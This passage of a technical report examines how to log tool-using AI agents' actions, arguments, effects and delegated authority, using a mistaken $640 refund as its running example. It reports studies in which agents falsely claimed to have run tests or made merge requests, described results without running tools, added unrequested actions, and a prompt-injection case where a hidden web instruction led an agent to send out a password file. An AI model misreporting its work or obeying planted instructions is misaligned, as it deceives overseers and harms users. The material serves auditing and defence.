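- Action: payment agent, acting for Maya, refund of $640
- Outcome: payment provider sent $640, with its reference number
- Remedy: the finance team can ask the provider to recall the payment

A reader who has never seen the agents could tell from these lines that the refund broke the rule and that Tom did not approve a specific amount. Published lists of fields are similar. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes the policy's identifier and version in its minimal record and requires logging of refused approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the instruction behind the action and the rule that the access check applied.

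Such entries take up little space. At one kilobyte each, a company with a thousand runs a day and 100 calls per run would store about 37 GB a year, roughly an eighth of what the text would take up even without repeats. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

### A study of 63 public documents

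Shi and DiFranzo provide the main evidence that records of authority lag behind records of activity. They collected 63 public documents about systems that act through tools. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the other 17 were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They started from known works and searched academic databases and official documentation for more. Each document had to describe a system that does more than generate text, in enough detail to rate at least two of the functions they were studying. They chose documents rich in detail, so the collection isn't a representative sample.

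One person then rated how clearly each document described each function. A rating of "partly" meant the document mentioned something relevant, such as human review, but left its role vague.

| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Traces or other monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
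| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Rows that add up to 62 leave out one document to which the function did not apply.

The gap is smaller than in the first column if partial descriptions count, with 60 documents covering traces and 40 covering repair. The result therefore depends heavily on where one coder drew the line between clear and partial descriptions, which no second coder checked. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But the other 17 documents showed the same pattern: nine clearly described traces, one a way to challenge an action, and none a way to repair it.

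Shi and DiFranzo read descriptions of agents, not the agents' logs, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Their study therefore supports only the conclusion that people who write about agents explain in detail how to see what an agent did, but are much vaguer about who can stop it or put things right.

### Detailed traces that leave out the permission

According to Shi and DiFranzo, the traces in these documents mainly help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks. They give three examples of what such traces can lack:

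- A tool history shows that an agent sent a message, but not which request justified the recipient, which company policy allowed it, or who can retract it.
- A coding agent's trace contains every edit to a repository, but not why a file shared with other people fell within the task.
- A booking log contains the call that made the booking, but doesn't establish that the traveler saw the final fare and cancellation terms before the purchase.

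Supporters of a complete record can point out that a full transcript would contain the user's request, and that a reader might be able to work out why the agent chose that recipient. But the transcript would contain the policy only if somebody had put it in the agent's context, and it might not show what the traveler saw.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that retaining everything would not close the gap. It would carry privacy risks and might not help the person harmed. The customer who placed order 7713 can't open the shop's trace and may not know that an agent handled the complaint.

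Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which links the event to the authority behind it, the policy, the person responsible, and a procedure that can change the result. They propose a single record for each action, with an identifier and different extracts for different readers. An auditor would see policy versions and overrides, while a customer would see only the action that affected them, the reason given for it, and where to seek a correction. They have not tested these proposals.

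### An Internet-Draft that links requests to actions

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has received a proposal for recording these links. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Each company may have logged its own part, but unless something ties those logs to the original request, the user can't tell whose agent made the mistake or who owes a refund.

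In this design, the user, the agent, and the outside service or tool each produce records. An auditing service, which is supposed to be independent of all three, stores the records. It can also gather evidence about the software that produced them, and register the records in an append-only log so that nobody can later deny they existed. An auditor, who doesn't have to trust the agent, then compares the records with what the user wanted and what the agent had permission to do.

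The draft divides an agent's interactions into user-facing ones, such as prompts, approvals and refusals, and system-facing ones, such as tool calls and handoffs to other agents. Traditional logs usually cover only the system-facing interactions. An entry such as "payment executed" shows that money moved, but not whether anybody asked for the payment or approved it.

To connect the two, the draft proposes four types of record, for interactions, actions, delegations, and permission changes. Every record carries an identifier for the whole run and another for the event that led to it. The sample action record names the agent, the user it acted for, the service, the operation, and the permission with its expiry time. It also links to the user interaction that prompted the action. In another example, a user approves a request that lets an agent change a calendar it could previously only read.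 An auditor who reads the permission records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

The sample action record has no field for a call's arguments or result. For order 7713, it would show that the payment agent had permission to issue refunds and used the refund operation on Maya's behalf, but it would omit the $640, as OpenTelemetry's default log does. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders and expect the outside service to record the outcome. But an authority record without the amount couldn't show whether Tom had approved this refund.

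The design also fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The identifiers that link the records could let companies follow one user's activity across several services.

An Internet-Draft is not a standard. Individuals can submit one, it expires after six months, and the IETF asks readers to treat it as work in progress. The current version is dated September 7, 2026 and expires on March 11, 2027. The May version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), had the same four record types but not the flight example.

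In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined on July 6. An IETF working group has adopted a related draft on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). The group is continuing the draft under a new name.

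### Why an agent's account is not a record

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to keep the audit store separate from the agent because outsiders won't accept an agent's record of itself as proof. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, makes the same point about commercial disputes. An agent will confidently explain why it made a transaction, but the explanation is weak evidence if somebody contests the deal, because it is one participant's testimony and has to be checked against other evidence. A record comes from a source other than the agent's narration, such as the scaffold's log of a tool call or the payment provider's entry for a transfer.

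*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the scaffolds' logs in 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a message referred to only about one action in eleven. The figure is low partly because the method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about editing 39 files would count as mentioning one action. A short summary also can't mention every action.

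Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had created a request to merge its changes, but the log contained no such command. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The study doesn't show how common false claims are, because the AI model's checks often didn't match the researchers' judgments.

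Users also complain that agents misreport their own actions. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts. Of these, 679 (about 10%) described this problem, for example an agent claiming work it hadn't done. People choose which failures to post about, so this share doesn't show how often agents misreport their actions.

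The scaffold's log is better evidence than the agent's summary, but an outsider may not be able to rely on it either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log a scaffold kept about itself. Chained fingerprints caught none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold caught all 28.

### What the access-control system keeps

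An agent's log should record authority even if the company already has an access-control system, because that system lists only what the agent may do in general. An investigator needs to know what the agent was allowed to do when it acted, and whether anybody had approved that particular action. For example, permission to issue refunds could cover both a $64 refund and a $640 one, without showing whether anybody had approved either.

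Zhao works through an invented example of a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before any document goes to an outside address. Three systems keep separate logs:

| Log | Email of March 4 | Email of March 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | Cites an approval by its identifier | Contains only a confirmation from the chat window |
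| The authorization server, which issues permissions | A user approved this recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | No approval covers this email |
| The mail gateway, which delivers the email | Delivered at 10:02:15, with a matching recipient and attachment | Delivered to an outside address |
| Verdict | Followed the policy | Broke the policy |

The authorization server's log is essential here, but it doesn't record what the agent sent. The mail gateway's log records the delivery but not the approval. If Tom gave that approval by clicking a button in the agent's own interface, the shop's access-control system might have no record of it.

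The objection is therefore right that the agent's log doesn't need a copy of every permission, but the log does need the identifier of the approval the agent relied on. The access-control system has to keep its own log of approvals for as long as somebody might dispute the action.

The business rule may be in yet another place. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system that decided which customers needed further identity checks, based on policy documents that the compliance team updated periodically. After a failure, the company made the system log the document's identifier, the fingerprint of that version and the time whenever a tool call fetched a policy document. An auditor could then tie each decision to the version in use.

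*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) takes the position furthest. It requires approval, action and outcome to be in the same record, and treats missing evidence as a failure of authorization. Zhao disagrees about missing evidence. In the invented firm, one hour of the authorization server's log disappeared when the firm moved its storage, and Zhao argues that it would be a mistake to call an email from that hour a violation, because somebody may have approved it. The stricter rule suits the moment before an action, when a system can refuse to make a payment that it can't record, but a gap discovered months later doesn't prove that anybody broke a rule.

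### How far the case goes

Many agents don't need this kind of record. Neely considers a chat log enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but not for one that spends money, commits the business to something or advises customers. Neely also describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could issue refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped one for $40. A similar control tied to the price of order 7713 would have stopped the $640.

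Recording who approved what also creates a record of employees' decisions. In a survey of practitioners, *Accountability Capture* (2025) found signs that record-keeping changes people's behavior, for better and for worse. A supervisor in Tom's position might read requests more carefully, or stop approving anything unusual.

The biggest weakness is that records of authority and outcomes don't show why something went wrong. A shop that kept only those records might recover the money and still not know what to fix.

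## Tool calls, their arguments and their effects

Under all three positions, the log should show that the payment agent called the refund tool, but they differ on what it should record about the call's arguments, result and effect. One log entry per call often can't cover the arguments, result and effect, because the arguments can change before they reach the payment provider and the provider's reply may not match what happened to the money.

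### The life of one call

The model proposes a call, the scaffold passes it on, alters it or blocks it, and an outside service carries out any call that gets through. In experiments on how tools report back to agents, Wang (*Callability Is Not Operability*, 2026) recorded separately whether the service accepted the request, started work, made the change permanent, produced a response and delivered it. A log that holds only "sent" and "replied" does not separate these stages.

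Suppose the shop's payment provider is Stripe. A record of the refund for order 7713 might look like this:

| Stage | What to record | Refund for order 7713 |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes the call | Call identifier, the model call behind it, tool name, arguments, time | Payment agent asks for a refund of 64000 cents |
| The scaffold checks it | Verdict, who or what gave it, any change to the arguments | Tom approves, arguments unchanged |
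| The scaffold sends it | Tool version, exact arguments as sent, attempt number, time | 64000 cents, first attempt |
| The provider accepts it | The provider's own identifier | Stripe's refund identifier |
| A reply arrives, or doesn't | Status, result or error, time | Success |
| The effect settles | Final state and reference number in the outside system | $640 on the customer's card a week later |

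The exact figure helps an investigator. Stripe takes amounts in cents, so confusing dollars with cents would change the refund by a factor of 100. This refund is off by a factor of ten, which looks more like an extra zero. If the model had proposed 6400 and the scaffold had sent 64000, the error would have come from the scaffold. A log with one field for arguments, like OpenTelemetry's entry for a tool call, can't show whether the error came from the model or the scaffold.

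The tool's version matters because the people who run a tool can change what it does without changing its name. OpenTelemetry's entry has no field for the version, but a fingerprint of the tool's definition could be used instead. A reader can follow the link to the model call behind the refund, and from there trace back to the handoff and Maya's request.

The log needs Stripe's reply as well as the exact arguments, because the arguments can leave out how much Stripe refunded. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a shop can't refund more than the original charge, so a $640 refund could go through only if the customer had paid for order 7713 and other orders in a single charge of, say, $900. If the payment agent had left out the amount, Stripe would have refunded the whole $900, and the arguments would have shown no amount.

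### Why a successful reply doesn't prove the effect

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call in terms of the action *a*, the response *r*, and the state of the outside world before and after, *S* and *S′*. Agent software usually treats *r* as a faithful report of the change from *S* to *S′*. They list four situations in which that goes wrong:

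- The connection times out after the request has gone out. The agent receives an error, though the action may have gone through.
- The action goes through, but a check straight afterwards reads an old copy of the data.
- Only part of the action goes through, and the reply may still report success.
- Somebody else changes the data after the agent reads it, and the agent's action fails.

A refund can also look finished long before the money arrives. According to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, "Refunded" means that Stripe has started the refund, which normally takes 5 to 10 business days to reach the customer. The customer's bank can still return the money, which can take up to 30 days. A log that ended with the reply would show a success even if the refund later failed. The shop should therefore record the notices that Stripe sends when a refund changes or fails, and link them to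 the original call. Speed also matters for the $640, because the shop can cancel some card refunds, but only by hand in Stripe's dashboard and for a short time.

An error can also mislead. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as undetermined when its servers return a general error (code 500), because the operation may have gone through. OpenTelemetry gives "timeout" as an example of an error type, and a reader who sees that beside a refund might conclude that no money moved. The status field therefore needs a third value, "unknown", to use until somebody has checked the outcome.

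Wang formalizes the problem with two histories, *h*, in which the refund went through, and *h′*, in which it didn't. If the reply is lost in both, the agent sees the same timeout, but it should resend the refund only after *h′*. No model, however capable, can reliably choose correctly from the timeout alone. The tool can supply more evidence, such as a way to look up the refund, or make a second attempt harmless.

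A call can also succeed and do more than anybody asked. In a test described in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), an agent had to answer a client's complaint about timeouts. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and also added a comment to a linked support ticket. A record that covered only the requested outcome would show a success and omit the comment.

The agent's own message is even weaker evidence, and the quickest way to check it is often to read the exact arguments. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an email that mentioned an attached handbook, although the call that sent it included no attachment. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports eight runs in which the agent described a plausible result without running any tool.

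### Retries

After a timeout, software usually retries the request, and the retry can send a second refund. Payment companies deal with this through an idempotency key, a value that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver treats repeats as one operation. If a shop repeats a refund request with the same key and the same arguments, Stripe returns the first result and marks the reply as a replay. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours, after which the same key can start a new refund.

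The log should record the idempotency key, the attempt number and whether the reply was marked as a replay. Two successful replies could mean two refunds, or one refund and one replay, and their contents alone don't show which. Stripe also replays its own general errors, so a log could show three failures in a row for a refund that went out on the first attempt.

A scaffold that computes the idempotency key itself can give the same action two different keys. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the model proposes the same refund again but rewords the reason, the key changes, and the provider can't tell that the two requests are the same. Recording the key with each request at least lets an investigator see that the keys differed.

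Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues measured how much a check before retrying helps. Agents running on a small Google model carried out two office tasks in a simulator that injected faults. One version retried after every error. The other looked at the outside system first and retried only if the action hadn't gone through. Each figure below comes from 25 runs:

| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicate effects, plain retry | Runs with duplicate effects, check first |
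|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate a customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Record an invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Record an invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, the plain-retry agents reached the right final state on the invoice task in 96% of runs, although 76% of runs contained duplicate writes. A log that recorded only final states would therefore miss most of the duplicates. These percentages are weak evidence about real services, because the simulator made 35% of calls time out at that level and there were only two tasks.

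Wang found a similar effect with three stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that handled repeats and exposed an action's state reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Letting agents check the result reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 points, though this reduction varied a lot between models. Wang chose workloads that trigger these failures, so the figures don't measure how common the failures are.

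### Work that finishes later

Some tool calls return before their result is ready. Under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can answer a tool call with a task identifier and the status "working". The scaffold then asks for updates until the task ends. The first reply doesn't contain the result, so the log needs the task identifier, each change of status and the final result.

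The statuses are easy to misread. "Completed" includes tool calls that returned an error as their result, and "failed" applies only to errors in the protocol itself. A manager who counted completed tasks would overestimate how many succeeded. Cancelling a task may not stop it, since the server only has to acknowledge the request. If Maya had noticed the $640 and cancelled in time, the log could show an acknowledged cancellation and a refund that went out anyway.

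The Model Context Protocol also lets a server delete a task after a set period (one hour in one of its examples), so the shop has to copy the result before then.

When an operation has several parts, the log should record a status for each one. If an agent emails an invoice to three people and reaches only two, a single "success" or "error" for the whole call would be wrong.

### State before and after

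The scaffold can confirm a call's effect by reading the affected record before and after the call. For order 7713, the first reading would show a $900 charge with nothing refunded, and the second would show $640 refunded. Fingerprinting a file before and after the call would show whether it changed, and saving a copy of the old version would let somebody restore it.

The check has to cover the right details. Checking only that a refund exists for order 7713 would miss that the refund is larger than the order's price. For the invoice task, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues required the row to exist with the correct invoice number and amount, because a half-finished write can leave a row behind. Somebody has to write a check like this for each kind of action. A check can also run too early and read old data, in which case the entry should be "unknown" and the scaffold should check again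 later.

A difference between the readings before and after a call doesn't prove that the agent caused it. Tom could have issued a refund by hand between them. If the outside system numbers its versions, recording the number at each reading shows whether another change came in between. The readings cover only what the scaffold looks at. In the complaint test, comparing the inbox before and after would have missed the comment on the ticket. Each reading also puts more customer data into the log, so the shop would reasonably take readings only for payments, deletions, messages and other effects that are hard to undo.

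The best evidence of the effect is often the receiving system's own log, if the shop can find the right entry in it. Stripe recommends putting the shop's own identifier in the refund's metadata when creating it, so that the shop can match later notices to the refund even if the original reply never arrived. The shop's log would hold Stripe's refund identifier. For many card refunds, Stripe also provides a reference number that the customer's bank can look up, but it can take up to seven business days to arrive, so the scaffold has to add it to the log later.

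Without shared identifiers, an investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which would probably work for a $640 refund at a shop that rarely issues refunds, but not for fifty $64 refunds on the same afternoon.

### Capture inside the agent's program or at its boundary

Most logging happens inside the agent's program, through code added to the scaffold or its framework. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that fewer methods record activity from outside, at a gateway, a protocol or the operating system, and only a few do both.

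Logging code that runs inside the agent's program can record proposed arguments, blocked calls and the user request that led to each call. But it records a shell command as one call, even if the command starts a script that reads a hundred files and sends them somewhere, so the log might contain only "run script" and "success". It also misses any tools that nobody has connected to it, and a compromised agent may be able to interfere with the log.

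A gateway is a server that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. It records what each agent sent and received, whichever framework the agent uses, but it misses any call that bypasses it.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent's activity from the operating system, without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the system. One set of probes attaches to the encryption and decryption functions in libraries such as OpenSSL and copies the agent's exchanges with the model unencrypted. Another records which programs start, which files they open and which connections they make.

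AgentSight then links the two streams by building a family tree of the programs the agent started, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matching file names, web addresses and commands in the response to those in the system's events. A second AI model reads the combined trace and reports anything suspicious. In one test, a web page with a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send the machine's password file (which lists user accounts) to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the attack. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the tool raises false alarms.

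They measured the cost on three jobs with Claude Code:

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure of under 3% is the average of these, 2.9%. Each job ran only three times with the tool and three times without, and the largest overhead was 1.1 seconds, so normal variation in the model's speed could explain much of the measured overhead. The overhead seems small enough for most uses.

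Process family trees and time windows can miss a connection that passes through a file. In a test in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program on the same machine then read it. Langfuse, which logs from inside the application, recorded the agent's own events but nothing the other program did. Agent-Warden marks each file that the agent's programs write and each program that later reads one. It rebuilt the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%.

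Cui and colleagues designed the case to expose this gap, and Langfuse could have linked the two programs if both had passed along a trace identifier. Agent-Warden misses programs that access files through memory mapping or io_uring, a newer Linux interface. It also loses its marks when the machine restarts and sometimes links programs that exchanged no data. It doesn't record prompts, so it can't show why the agent ran the script.

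| Where the capture happens | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scaffold | Proposed arguments, blocked calls, links to the user's request | What a shell command sets off, and tools without logging code |
| At a gateway | Arguments as sent and replies, for every agent that uses it | Calls that go another way, and the reasons for them |
| In the operating system | Programs started, files used, connections made | Purpose, and what a remote service did with a request |
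| In the receiving system | The effect itself | What the user asked for and why the agent acted |

For order 7713, the operating system's record would add little. A $64 refund and a $640 refund both look like one encrypted connection to the payment provider, so matching the scaffold's log with Stripe's would help the shop more. For a coding agent that runs shell commands all day, the operating system may have the only record of what those commands did. Capture at this level is becoming easier to set up, and OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of its own eBPF tool for Linux applications that are already running on October 30. But probes that copy decrypted traffic collect everybody's text, including passwords, which defeats the purpose of leaving content out by default.

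### Removing passwords and personal data

Exact arguments can contain passwords and personal data. Passwords and access tokens are easier to handle, because an investigator needs to know only which one the agent used. The scaffold can log a label such as "payments key 2" instead. It can also add the real key only when it sends the call, so that the key never reaches the model or the log of proposed arguments.

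Personal data is harder to remove because an investigator may need it to recognise the mistake. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives* on 240 synthetic runs of data-processing workflows, 210 of them with a planted fault. In one faulty run, the workflow produced 16 records for customer B instead of 64 for customer A. A diagnostic program read the trace and proposed a repair, which the researchers ran to see whether the output was correct.

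Of the 210 faults, 60 involved the wrong customer's records or a mixture of customers. The program found all 60 in the raw traces. It found none after the researchers blanked out everything that matched common patterns for emails, phone numbers and keys, and none after they deleted the fields that name customers. The trace no longer showed whether the customer in the request was the customer in the records.

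Removal didn't protect the customers either. An attacking program still identified the right customer from a list of 32 candidates in 225 of the 240 runs after pattern-based removal, and in 221 after field removal. Email addresses had remained in encoded form, for example inside notifications.

Two other methods worked better. One replaces each identifier with a made-up code that stays the same throughout a run but changes between runs. The other removes the identifiers and adds the result of a comparison, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". With either method, the diagnostic program repaired as many faults as it did with the raw trace, and the attacking program identified nobody. In a further test with 42 faults, a separately written diagnostic program fixed all of them with the codes and 39 with the comparisons. Xu and colleagues designed the codes around the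 identifier formats in their test data, so real logs with less tidy data would probably leak more.

For order 7713, it would be useful to record whether the amount is above the price of the order and whether the invoice address belongs to the customer. The scaffold has to make these comparisons before it removes the originals, and somebody has to think of them in advance, which is a reason to keep the exact arguments in a restricted store as well.

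Ordinary numbers can also identify people. In 97 of the 240 runs, an attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer, whichever of 15 methods the researchers used to reduce the trace. Deleting certain counts from the version with comparisons stopped this without affecting the original program's repairs. A refund amount carries the same risk, because anyone with access to the shop's payment records could look up who received $640 that day, but an investigator needs the amount.

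## Who authorized the action: identities, permissions, approvals and delegation

The shop's log and Stripe's could match on every detail of the $640 refund without showing whether anyone was authorized to send it. An investigator would also need to know whom the payment agent was acting for, what the shop allowed that person and the agent to do at the time, and what Tom had approved.

### Fields that connect an action to a person

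Suppose Maya may refund up to $100, and the payment agent, which handles refunds for the whole shop, may refund up to $1,000. A log entry that connected the refund to her would need these fields:

| Field | What it identifies | Order 7713 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organization the agent acts for | Maya |
| Agent identity | The software and its owner | Payment agent, owned by the finance team |
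| Agent instance | The running copy that acted | The copy that started at 14:58 |
| Session | The conversation or job it was working on | Maya's session about the complaint |
| Permissions granted | What each party could do | Maya up to $100, payment agent up to $1,000 |
| Expiry | When the permission ran out | 15:05 |
| Policy decision and rule version | The verdict and the rule behind it | Allowed under the payment agent's limit; refund policy version 12 not checked |
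| Human approval | Who approved, and what they saw | Tom, "refund for order 7713", no amount |

The log should record both the agent's identity and its instance, which are easy to confuse. If ten copies of the payment agent are running, the identity shows who owns the software, and the instance shows which copy sent the $640. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the distinction came up at a recent IETF meeting because OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account, has not always been precise about it. One copy may serve several employees at once, so the log should also record the session.

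The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check the identity at every critical operation. But an identity that lasted four minutes is little use to an auditor a year later unless something still links it to an owner. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore favors a stable record for each agent, with short-lived credentials attached. When the company stops using the agent, the record changes to "retired" and stays on file.

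### When people and agents share an account

The quickest way to give an agent access to a system is to let it use a person's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as a common pattern. Agents that employees install on their own computers also often run under the employee's account.

If an agent signs in with Maya's account, the payment system records the agent's refunds as hers. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, compares this to giving another person your password. In comments to NIST, it warned that investigators then can't determine whether the person or the agent was responsible. Members of its group reported seeing AI assistants at private equity firms sign in to SharePoint and email this way.

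A shared service account, which is a login that belongs to software, makes it unclear who acted. Suppose the payment agent, a nightly billing program and two people in finance all reach Stripe with the same key. Stripe's entry identifies only the key, so it would look the same if Tom had sent the $640 by hand. As NIST points out, a static key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it.

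Neither the shop nor Maya could then prove whether she had made a refund. Non-repudiation is the security term for evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action, and NIST singles out financial transactions and health information as areas that depend on it. NIST's remedy is to give every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

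Linking an agent's actions to the user matters as much as giving the agent its own identifier. *Authorization Architectures* examines Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service in which each agent runs under its own role. Every call traces back to that role but doesn't identify the person who asked for the work. At the shop, this arrangement would replace "Maya" with "payment agent" in the log entry.

The paper also cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software. In the survey, only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. A company that could do this everywhere except in one old system would be in the other 72%, so the survey doesn't show that most agent actions are untraceable.

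### Delegation step by step

Under OAuth, an authorization server issues tokens, pieces of data that a service accepts as evidence of permission. A token usually expires quickly and contains claims, such as whom it concerns and which service should accept it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how software can trade one token for another when it acts for someone else.

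An agent can act for a user, Maya, through impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the agent's token identifies only Maya, so the service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, the token identifies both Maya and the agent acting for her.

For order 7713, delegation could work like this:

1. Maya signs in, and the shop's authorization server issues a token whose subject ("sub") is Maya. An optional claim, "may_act", lists the support agent as somebody who may act for her.
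2. The support agent sends the server Maya's token as the "subject_token" and its own as the "actor_token". It asks for a token to use with the payment agent.
3. The server checks both and returns a token whose subject is still Maya. An "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the support agent.
4. The support agent passes this token to the payment agent with the refund request. The payment agent sends it to the server along with its own token and asks for one that the shop's refund service will accept.
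5. The server returns a final token that lists the payment agent as the current actor, with the support agent nested inside.

The three tokens would differ as follows:

| Claim | Maya's token | Support agent's token | Payment agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Actor ("act") | None | Support agent | Payment agent, then support agent |
| May act for the subject ("may_act") | Support agent | Payment agent | None |
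| Intended recipient ("aud") | Authorization server | Payment agent | Refund service |
| Permissions ("scope") | Orders, refunds | Refunds | Refunds |

Written out in full, the payment agent's token contains:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-authorization-server",
  "aud": "refund-service",
  "sub": "maya",
  "scope": "refunds",
  "iat": 1796137200,
  "exp": 1796137500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
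    "act": {
      "sub": "support-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim is the server that issued the token. The "iat" and "exp" claims are the times of issue and expiry in seconds since the start of 1970, here five minutes apart. The outermost "act" is the agent using the token now, and the most deeply nested one is the agent that acted first. If the payment agent had sent Maya's token in step 4 without its own, the server could have issued only an impersonation token. That token would have the same claims except "act", so the refund would look like Maya's own work.

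The nested "act" claims hold only facts that identify each actor, so an auditor can't tell from the final token when each handoff happened or what permission came with it. The shop's log should therefore record each exchange separately, with its time and the permissions before and after. The standard also doesn't provide a consistent way to classify an actor as a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one.

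Anyone reading the nested list also has to trust the authorization server, because the support agent hasn't signed anything in it. *Authorization Architectures* describes newer schemes in which each agent signs its own step and anyone with the right public key can check the chain. These are early proposals, and every agent in the chain has to support them.

### Whose limit applies

The payment agent's refund limit is $1,000 and Maya's is $100. If the refund service receives a request for $640 and checks only the agent's limit, the refund goes through, and Maya has used the agent to do something she couldn't do herself. Somebody who planted an instruction in a customer's note could do the same. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of someone who has less.

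The remedy is to allow only what every grant in the chain permits. The effective permission *E* is the intersection of the grants, *E* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ, which for spending limits is the smallest limit. Maya's limit is $100 and the payment agent's is $1,000, so the effective limit is $100, and the service would have refused the $640. Adding the refund policy, which caps a refund at the price of the order, lowers the limit to $64.

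For the support agent, the limit depends on the authority it may pass on, which is at most what Maya gave it. The agent can't issue refunds itself, so counting its own powers would reduce the limit to zero and make every handoff pointless. *Authorization Architectures* similarly requires that no step grant more authority than it received.

Token exchange doesn't enforce this. Jones and colleagues suggest restricting the scope of delegated tokens, but they don't require a new token to be narrower than the one it came from. They also tell the receiving service to ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. So either the authorization server has to work out the intersection before it issues the token, or the refund service has to look up Maya's limit itself.

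A scope such as "refunds" doesn't specify an amount. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth standard, can add structured details such as a maximum. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a ceiling of $1,500, and an agent that finds one for $847. The paper found no standard way for software to represent how the user's request was narrowed to a charge of exactly $847.

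The log needs to record each grant as well as the combined limit. If it records only "allowed", nobody can tell whether the check compared $640 with $100 or with $1,000. Adding the combined limit would show that, but not which grant was wrong.

The intersection doesn't suit every case. A program that issues refunds every night on a schedule may not be acting for any user. Its own limit then applies, and the log should identify whoever set up the schedule. A supervisor's approval can also legitimately raise a limit. If Tom may approve up to $2,000, his approval of a $640 refund would grant new permission for that refund only, and Maya's $100 limit would no longer apply to it.

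Combinations of permitted actions are harder to control. The first agent needed permission to read orders and to send email, so it might pass the checks on each call and still send an invoice to an outside address. *Authorization Architectures* reviews ten families of security mechanisms and finds none that limits what an agent may do with information it has gathered across several permitted calls. A log that shows valid permissions for each call therefore doesn't prove that the whole run was acceptable.

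### The chain at the time of the call

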